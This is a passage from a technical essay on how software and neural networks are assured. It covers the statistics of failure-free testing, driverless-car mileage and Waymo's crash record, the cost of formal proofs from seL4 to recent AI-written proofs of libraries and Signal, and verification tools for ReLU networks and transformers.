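With $\theta = 0.9$ the bound is about $0.04/n$, compared with about $1/n$ for the assessor who knew nothing. A 90% belief that the program is perfect therefore reduces the testing needed by a factor of about 24, but that still leaves about 47,000 of Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years. The assessor also needs some basis for the 90%. A formal proof is a good one, provided that the specification covers the failures in question.

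The method works better when the target is modest, as Littlewood shows with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code and acts only when the reactor needs shutting down. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Showing with 99% confidence that the main system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 requires 46,000 simulated demands without a failure, and researchers ran a test of this size.

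To combine the two, Littlewood assumes the worst about the backup. If it has any flaw, it fails every time the main system does. Suppose that the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and that there is a 1% chance that the backup is flawed. If these are independent, the chance that both systems fail on a demand is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}.$$

This kind of independence is more plausible than the kind Butler and Finelli rejected, because it doesn't require two flawed programs to fail on different inputs. Testing the combined system to the same level would take several million demands.

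### How many miles a driverless car needs

Matching human drivers is a much easier target than the airliner one. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, or about 270 times one per billion hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to this figure:

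$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

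Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the 100 cars. If their rate were 5% lower, the study would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

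Driverless Future, a blog about self-driving cars, objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is a fair point, but fatal crashes are about 8% less common than deaths, so counting them raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the larger estimates because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.

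The size of the fleet matters much more. In the exchange on the mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones called one of RAND's figures, 400 years for 8.8 billion miles, "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before the cars go into mass use, not whether cars already in mass use have turned out to be safe. Both are right, because a large fleet makes the test practical but exposes its passengers and everyone else on the road to cars that have not yet been shown to be safe.

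Strigini and colleagues have also reworked the problem with conservative Bayesian inference. In a simple version, the assessor has some prior confidence that the cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, all the remaining doubt sits just above the human rate. Let $h$ be the human rate. After $m$ miles without a death, the odds that the cars are at least as safe as humans have grown by a factor of

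$$e^{(h - h/10)\,m}.$$

Prior evidence reduces the miles needed only if the assessor has a lot of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 76 million miles to reach 95% confidence, but one who starts at 50% needs about 300 million, slightly more than RAND's figure.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, now has a fleet on the scale Jones had in mind, at least in miles. It published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. The comparison includes every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

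The difference is too large to be due to chance. Waymo produced the analysis itself, but a smaller independent study also found fewer crashes. It reported 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, and Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes, or 55 fewer. That means about three crashes against an expected 58, so at most about three were fatal. The table shows what an assessor could claim about the 271 million miles for each possible number of fatal crashes, using the exact version of the zero-failure rule for small counts.

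| Fatal crashes in the record | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to get below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even with no fatal crashes, the record falls just short of what Kalra and Paddock required. Drivers at the 2013 national rate would have been involved in about three deaths over this distance, so the record could not have shown much improvement. With one fatal crash, the record alone would be compatible with a rate well above that of human drivers.

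It is still reasonable to expect fewer deaths from cars that have so few serious crashes, but this assumes that a serious Waymo crash is about as likely to kill someone as a serious crash of a human-driven car. That assumption could be wrong if the software had a rare fault that caused unusually violent crashes, and a few hundred million miles might not reveal such a fault.

The mileage also comes from more than one system, because Waymo has changed its software and cars over the years. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, the mileage count restarts at zero with each new version. How long it then takes to collect enough evidence depends on the claim. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. In half a week, a version as good as the past average would have one or two injury crashes where human drivers would have seven or eight, which is usually enough to show that it is better.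 Evidence about serious crashes would take three or four weeks. For deaths, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for about 16 months and have no fatal crash in that time.

Few companies would keep known bugs in their cars for 16 months to finish a statistical test. An assessor can carry over some confidence from earlier versions, and Strigini says later work accounts for changes to a car or its use. To do this, the assessor needs more than a count of miles driven; they need an argument about what an update could have affected.

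The choice of roads also limits the result. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 is an average over all US roads, including rural highways, so it isn't quite the right comparison for city streets. Waymo instead compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, but its results then apply only to those areas. The advantage also varies between cities and is largest in Phoenix, as Archer (2026) reports in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*. According to an earlier edition of Waymo's data page, its human benchmarks were for surface streets, so they cannot support a claim about freeways, where Waymo suspended its driverless rides in November 2026, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

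### Claims that no number of miles can support

Testing could always bound a failure rate in principle, since the zero-failure rule works for any rate above zero. The problem was the amount of testing required, which is still impractical for flight software at $10^{-9}$ per hour. For cars, it became practical once a company had thousands of vehicles carrying passengers, first for bounding the rate of injuries and, after a few more years of driving, perhaps the rate of deaths.

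Testing alone cannot, even in principle, show that a system has zero risk. If testers run $n$ trials, a system that fails on average once in $100n$ trials has about a 99% chance of passing all $n$, however large $n$ is.

No test record can guarantee that the rate will stay the same under new conditions either. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's records contain no such inputs, because maintenance isn't part of normal use. A customer then installs the software somewhere that occasionally produces the combination. All the other inputs are the same as before, but the software fails repeatedly despite its perfect record.

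They also describe a real assessment of software whose developers had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS and were sure it had none. The software did not need location data, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Hours of failure-free running with GPS available could not have revealed the dependence.

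## What it costs to prove software correct

Unlike a test record, a proof made from the code also covers conditions that nobody thought to try. Computer scientists worked out the basic method in the late 1960s, but for the next fifty years hardly anyone used it on a whole program, because the proofs took too long to write. In 2026 AI agents began to write them at scale, and proving some properties no longer takes as long.

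### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example of how much work it used to take to prove software correct is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the memory and the processor and keeps the other programs apart. Its developers in Sydney finished the proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The team wrote all 200,000 lines of the proof by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle.

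The theorem is that the C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes the effect of each request to the kernel without settling every detail. For example, it lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run, whereas the C code has to pick one. The team defined when a state of the C program matches a state of the specification, and then proved that every kernel call takes matching states to matching states. By induction, the states still match after any sequence of calls.

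This is a much stronger result than the one Airbus got from Astrée. A kernel that never crashed but ignored every request would fail this check, even though it would pass Astrée's.

The team assumed that the hardware works, that the compiler translates C correctly, and that the assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are right. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein proved that the compiled machine code does what the C code does, which removed the need to trust the compiler but not the hardware.

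Designing, documenting, writing and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years, roughly 20 of them for the proof. Much of that time went into developing new tools and methods, and Trustworthy Systems thought that doing it all again would take less than ten.

Some customers were already paying more than the cost of seL4 for weaker assurance. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the rule of thumb for the second-highest level was $1,000 per line of code, or $8.7 million for a kernel of this size. seL4 would have been more expensive only if a person-year cost more than about $350,000. Testing and student projects had found 16 errors in the C code before the main verification began, and the verification found another 144 that they had missed.

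Few programs are worth $1,000 a line. At seL4's rate, proving a million-line program correct would take nearly 2,900 person-years, or more than 1,100 at the rate the team expected for a second attempt. The work also continues after the first proof. By 2015, seL4's proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines as the developers added features and proved more about them. People therefore reserved proof for small, slowly changing code in which a single error could do a lot of damage.

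### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each library comes with one or more small test programs, called entry points, that take an arbitrary string of bytes and pass it to the library.

The fuzz test for cJSON is typical. cJSON is a small C library that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. The test treats the first four bytes of its input as settings and parses the rest as JSON. If the parsing succeeds, the test converts the result back to text and frees the memory. The fuzzer keeps supplying new inputs and checks for crashes.

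Such a test already contains most of a specification, because everyone agrees that the library shouldn't crash. To turn the test into a theorem, one replaces "the inputs the fuzzer happened to try" with "every input". If $H$ is the compiled test program and $x$ is its input, the statement is

$$\text{for all } x \text{ shorter than 64 MB, } H(x) \text{ exits normally.}$$

There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no fuzzer will ever get through them.

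Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and a company called Theorem had the AI model Claude prove statements of this kind in October 2026. They covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. "Exits normally" here excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). (An assertion is a check that programmers put in their own code, which stops the program if something they relied on turns out to be false.)

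Claude proved these statements about the compiled machine code, so the model describes how each processor instruction changes the registers and memory. A proof about the machine code needs no assumption about the compiler. It also avoids the need to model C, which is harder to specify precisely than a simple processor, and the same processor model works for programs in any other compiled language.

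The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so at that pace the work would take 18,000 person-years. This overstates the labor saved, because people would have found shorter proofs, but even a tenth of that labor would have made the project infeasible.

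Sometimes a proof fails because the claim being proved is false. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where a bug made the test crash, the library can be proved crash-free only after the bug is fixed, and users don't benefit from that proof until they update.

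### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The guarantee covers only the inputs the test accepts and the behavior it checks. The cJSON test stops immediately if the last byte of its input isn't zero, because text in C is supposed to end with a zero byte. A proof about this test wouldn't cover a program that passes cJSON a string without the final zero. It also wouldn't show that cJSON reads JSON correctly, since a version that misread every number could still exit normally.

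Stronger claims require somebody to supply a stronger specification. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. Python has no comparably exact standard, so when Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the language, it proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the usual interpreter, behaves. That proof can't show that the description is right, so the researchers relied on ordinary testing and ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the exceptions were known edge cases.

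Claude's proofs also use a limited machine model, which covers only single-threaded programs on RISC-V, an open processor design with a simple instruction set. They don't cover errors that arise when threads interfere with each other or when a program loads its libraries while it runs. But as Anthropic pointed out, most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them while the program runs.

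In mid-September 2026, security researchers at the company Zellic set out to do the same for x86, the processor design in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) explains why this is harder in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Even a trivial Linux program normally first runs start-up code from glibc, the standard C library, and this code calls a routine that compares two pieces of text. In the simple library that Claude's proofs used, that routine has 14 instructions and four branches. The version that glibc picked for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

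Zellic's researchers proved a security property for complete runs of a program, from launch to exit. They had to assume one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins. Leip regards building the machine model as one-time work that becomes small per program once enough programs share the model. That is reasonable for x86, but someone still has to build the model before the first proof.

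### Signal in four weeks

Signal's encryption protocol protects messages in the Signal app, and variants of it protect WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved the main security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and what it proved. The properties include forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a key today cannot read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation can become secret again after an attacker has had temporary access to a device.

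No fuzz test expresses anything like this, so the team had to write the specifications. AI models helped draft them, and people reviewed and approved every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs in Lean. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepted a proof only if it established the approved statement, so an agent could not succeed by proving an easier one.

DeepMind has published two figures for the length of the proof. The summary attached to the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", which is probably the source of the lower count in some reports. The figure to use is about 6.5 million lines, from the technical write-up by Chaudhuri and colleagues. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that a reader has to trust.

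Five people worked on DeepMind's Signal project for four weeks, according to *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026). That is 20 person-weeks for a program of about 140,000 machine instructions, or about a sixtieth of the time that seL4 took. The seL4 team proved that the code matches a complete description of its behavior and had to invent many of its tools, while DeepMind proved selected security properties and could build on earlier analyses of Signal. Still, a sixtyfold difference is too large to be explained by these factors alone.

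It also covers only human labor. DeepMind has not disclosed what the computing cost. According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), Google told Wired that the approach is computationally demanding, and Swarat Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

The team also tested whether their specifications would rule out faulty code. They put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the program. One left a conversation in an unsafe state, and the other broke the check on a public key when two users reconnected. In both cases the agents proved that the altered program violated the guarantees. This is good evidence that the theorems have some content, though two bugs are a small sample and both were already known. The team also found 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic work on part of the protocol.

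The theorems apply to one version of libsignal, compiled for ARM processors and running inside a small command-line program. They don't cover group chats, the phone apps or people who use several devices. They assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure and that an attacker learns nothing from timing or power use. Antipov mentions one attack the theorems don't rule out, in which a thief links an extra device to someone's account and reads the messages there without breaking any encryption.

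### How a defect gets past a valid proof

A correct proof can miss a defect if the specification is too weak, like the one that an empty list satisfies. In ordinary software the gap can be harder to notice. Suppose a routine takes a payment out of an account, and its specification requires only that the balance never falls below zero. If the programmer forgot to credit the money to the recipient, the routine can still be proved correct.

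A requirement can also look right but rule nothing out. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from an AI model that translates informal mathematics into Lean. The model was given a deliberately false claim, that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The model translated the claim but declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Likewise, if a software specification makes contradictory assumptions about the input, every routine satisfies it.

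In other cases the formal model doesn't match the program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. It returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Leading AI models scored near 100% for the syntax of such descriptions, but only about 46% for agreement with the real programs. Proofs about compiled code largely avoid this problem because the prover works on the program itself, but they still depend on descriptions of the processor and the operating system.

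A program proved correct can also fail because of bugs in the code it runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes running a fuzzer on a version of zlib with a correctness proof in Lean and finding a buffer overflow. The bug was in Lean's runtime, which supports every compiled Lean program. Despite the post's alarming title, the proof was fine, but it did not cover the runtime. A proof about the complete binary would have had to account for that code too, which is a strong argument for working at that level.

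AI models aren't yet reliable enough to both write and review specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI-written specifications for Rust programs left out necessary assumptions, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

### Whether proof is now cheap

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that AI can make formal verification practical for real-world systems, and Anthropic largely agrees. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the technology but more doubtful about the results. A machine checks the proofs, but someone still has to review the definitions, the machine model and the prover. Kang and Kim listed much the same conditions. Tolmach and Klaus likewise think the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

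It helps to separate the costs. Let $M$ be the cost of building and checking the machine model, $N$ the number of programs that share it, $S$ the cost of writing and reviewing one program's specification, and $P$ the cost of finding its proof. Then

$$\text{cost per program} = \frac{M}{N} + S + P.$$

AI has drastically reduced $P$, but how much total effort this saves depends on the other two terms. For seL4, eliminating the proof effort would have removed about 20 of the 25 person-years, leaving a fifth of the total. A fivefold reduction is nowhere near enough to make it feasible to verify a million-line program.

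For the fuzz tests, the other terms are small. All 239 theorems use the same machine model and make nearly the same claim, and the tests already existed. So the optimists are right about crashes and memory errors. Astrée, by contrast, needed years of adaptation to one family of programs and did not accept code that requests memory while it runs. Ordinary C libraries constantly request memory this way, and Claude proved theorems about 123 of them. Whether a program can crash is still undecidable in general, but these libraries had proofs that could be found once enough labor was available.

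The skeptics have the better argument in the case of Signal. A skeptical reader can ignore the 6.5 million lines of proof but has to read the 26,000 lines they depend on, about three times the length of seL4's C code. Some of those lines describe the processor, so the next project can reuse them. The rest are about Signal, and checking them takes someone who understands both cryptography and Lean. Few people do, and using agents doesn't increase their number.

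Much ordinary software is worse off still, because it has no specification to review. Keles compares a program to a car. A database is like the engine, whose job engineers can define exactly, and a user interface is like the seat, which people judge by how it feels. Cheaper proofs will help a lot with databases and compression libraries but very little with user interfaces. Requirements about the physical world raise further problems, which matter more for driverless cars.

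Making proofs easier to produce also weakens an informal safeguard. When a proof took years, the researchers' reputations depended on it, other experts reviewed it, and later projects built on it and found mistakes. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, but the number of reviewers has not grown to match. Keles therefore wants people to stop using the phrase and name the proved properties instead. This is good advice, since "verified JSON library" would be as ambiguous as "verified sorting routine".

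Most of these people have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic and Google sell the models that wrote the proofs, while Theorem and Zellic sell verification and security work. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells the kind of specification and modelling that the two of them call the bottleneck. These interests matter little for the published proofs, since anyone can run the checker again, but they matter more for predictions about how easily the next project will go, which nobody can check that way.

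### Why "unaffordable" needs a date

In July 2025, engineers at a blockchain company spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every transaction their system accepts can pay its fees. They wrote it by hand because AI agents were not much help at the time. In a later post on category.xyz, the company expected that agents could now do more than 95% of the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a stage in between, when Claude could complete many difficult steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project.

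A team that decided against a proof in mid-2025 because of the labor may have been right then but may be wrong now. If its assurance case contains the sentence "formal verification is not practical for this component", a later reader cannot tell whether the statement still holds. The sentence should include the date, the property to be proved, and separate cost estimates for the proof and the specification. An old estimate for the proof is probably far too high, but one for the specification may still be about right.

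The expense can also recur. DeepMind's theorems are about libsignal 0.105.4, and a later release will be a different binary with different instructions. Agents may be able to adapt the old proof cheaply, or they may have to redo much of it. A supplier who ships monthly updates but budgets for only one proof has left out most of the cost.

Whether a proof is affordable also depends on its benefit, which has risen over the same period. AI makes bugs easier to find and exploit, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting proofs. An obscure overflow in an XML library might once have gone unnoticed for a decade. If attackers can now find it in an afternoon, a proof that rules it out is worth paying more for.

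## Verifying a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

Training a neural network adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. People cannot read the result the way they read C code, but it is still a finite formula, and anyone who has the file can see every number in it. A prover can therefore work from the network itself, as the seL4 team worked from source code.

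Researchers have tested verification methods mostly on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

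*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) sets out ten properties that these networks should have. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The paper proves this for all 42 networks the property covers. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests cannot rule out mistakes in the situations between the ones tested.

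### Two cases for every unit

The ACAS Xu networks consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer with certain weights and passes the sum $z$ through the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The unit is on and outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive, and otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula. We could then use linear programming, a standard and efficient method, to check whether any input in a given range breaks the property.

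An ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. With unlimited computation we could check them all, so the guarantee is always available in principle for a network of this kind. The question is whether there is always a much faster way.

Katz and colleagues showed that there probably isn't, because the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the type called 3-SAT has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The construction goes as follows:

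1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not $x$" becomes $1 - x$.
2. For a clause with the three terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$. This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. Add up the results. With $n$ clauses, the sum is $n$ exactly when all of them are true.
4. Rule out inputs between 0 and 1, because a network accepts those too. For $x$ in that range, $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero only at the two ends, so we require it to be zero for every variable.

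Some permitted input now produces the output $n$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could verify every network quickly could therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

(The formula that Katz and colleagues print for step 4 doesn't work. It also lets $x = 1/2$ through, and two half-true terms would then make a clause count as true. The version above repairs this, and the theorem stands.)

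As with program errors, one bad input is enough to prove that a network violates a property, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that exists for every network that satisfies the property.

### Reluplex in 2017

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of the case distinctions. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming, by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent during the search. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into separate on and off cases only if that unit has needed five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

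Reluplex was still slow. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a certain limit when an intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four. It needed about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than $2^{300}$. Another property, tested on a single network, took 50 hours, and Reluplex reached no answer on a third.

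Two of the properties were false. In one case, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other property was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable on reflection, so the specification was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to continue.

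### Bounds and splits

Today's best tools combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch-and-bound, which a network with two units is enough to illustrate. Let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2,$$

and suppose we want to prove that $y \le 1$.

The simplest form of bound propagation pushes intervals through the network. The first unit outputs something in $[0, 2]$ and the second something in $[0, 1]$, so

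$$y \in [0 - 1,\; 2 - 0] = [-1, 2].$$

This doesn't prove the property, because the upper bound is 2. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same $x$, just as they didn't with $x - x$ in flight software.

The second unit switches on at $x = 1$, so we split the problem there. If $x \le 1$, that unit is off and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x \ge 1$, both units are on and $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The property holds in both cases, so it holds everywhere. The first unit never receives a negative number, so we didn't need to split on it and had two cases to check instead of four.

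Better bounds can make even this split unnecessary. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at least $\alpha z$. Using this for the second unit gives

$$y \le x - \alpha(x - 1) \le 2 - \alpha.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the bound of 2 again, but $\alpha = 1$ gives $y \le 1$ immediately. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically, and the α in its name refers to these slopes.

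In a large network, the bounds on thousands of units are each slightly loose, and often no choice of slopes is good enough to prove the property. The tool then uses branch-and-bound. It picks a unit that could be either on or off, creates a subproblem for each case, and computes new bounds for both (the β refers to how it includes the split in these bounds). It drops every subproblem in which the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. Because the network has finitely many units, this would always end with a proof or a counterexample if the tool had unlimited time and computed exactly. Splitting therefore adds completeness to bound propagation, which is only sound on its own, and accounts for most of the computation.

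### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, developers of these tools have compared them in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again on a single graphics card. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

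On ACAS Xu, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had spent 110 hours on one property and failed to solve it for four networks. PyRAT, one of the three tools, solved the same property for all 45 networks in about 73 seconds, not counting start-up time. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup. A guarantee for ACAS Xu that was partly impractical in 2017 now takes very little computing time.

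The guarantee still covers only the network's advice. Proving that an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision requires a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues had left that proof to future work.

Most of the other instances concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given image if it assigns the same label to every version of that image in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the main groups.

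| Networks | Parameters in each | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |

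The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The number of units that could be either on or off within the given range of inputs matters more. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units fixed.

One group of tiny sentence classifiers also somewhat inflates the overall figure of 94%. These classifiers account for nearly a third of the instances, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those, compared with 91% of the rest. Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones belong in the main track, so the competition measures progress on problems the field considers worth attempting, rather than the chance of success with a network that a company happens to have trained.

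The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances. Its developers built it with Claude in two months. AI has thus made writing verifiers less work, as it has with software proofs, but Vibecheck still has to do the same kind of search as the other verifiers.

### Transformers and low-precision networks

Large language models are transformers, a type of network in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the formula isn't linear even after every unit is fixed as on or off. This makes even very small transformers difficult to verify. Those in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

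One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for the next best tool. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of whether it is. Its designers removed nearly every instance for which they could find a counterexample, so a broken tool that always returned "the property holds" would also have scored 200.

In theory, transformers are at least as hard to verify as ACAS Xu, because they also contain ordinary layers of units, and the 3-SAT construction fits inside these. Some idealised transformers can simulate any program, which makes questions about their behaviour undecidable. Agarwal points out that this doesn't apply to language models in actual use, because they have finite precision and a limited context window (the amount of text they can take in at once). For them the relevant obstacle is NP-hardness. They have finitely many possible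 inputs, so exhaustive checking would work in principle, but there are far too many to check in practice. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or pieces of text, which gives about $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible inputs of just eight tokens.

Companies often quantise their networks, storing the parameters with fewer bits to save memory. This does not get around the theorem either, because the problem is NP-hard even with only a few bits of precision. The 3-SAT construction needs only small whole numbers as weights, and if the clauses are combined two at a time with $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 + y_2 - 1)$, no number in the network gets large.

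The traffic-sign classifiers in the competition are an extreme case of low precision, since almost all of their weights are either $+1$ or $-1$. No tool proved any property of them. α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and the other nine remained open. These results are a reason not to assume that low precision makes proofs easier, but they don't show that it makes them harder, because all nine open properties may also be false.

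*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) compares the competition's networks with language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Models of that size are more than a thousand times as large as VGG-16 and use attention in every layer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest so far to verifying a real language model, applying a related technique to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The aim was to certify that the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples.

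This isn't a strict proof, because the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but random trials and deliberate attacks showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, these tests found no errors. The property is also very weak, because a user can only replace whole tokens, and a region this small around one prompt almost certainly contains no other prompt.

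### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

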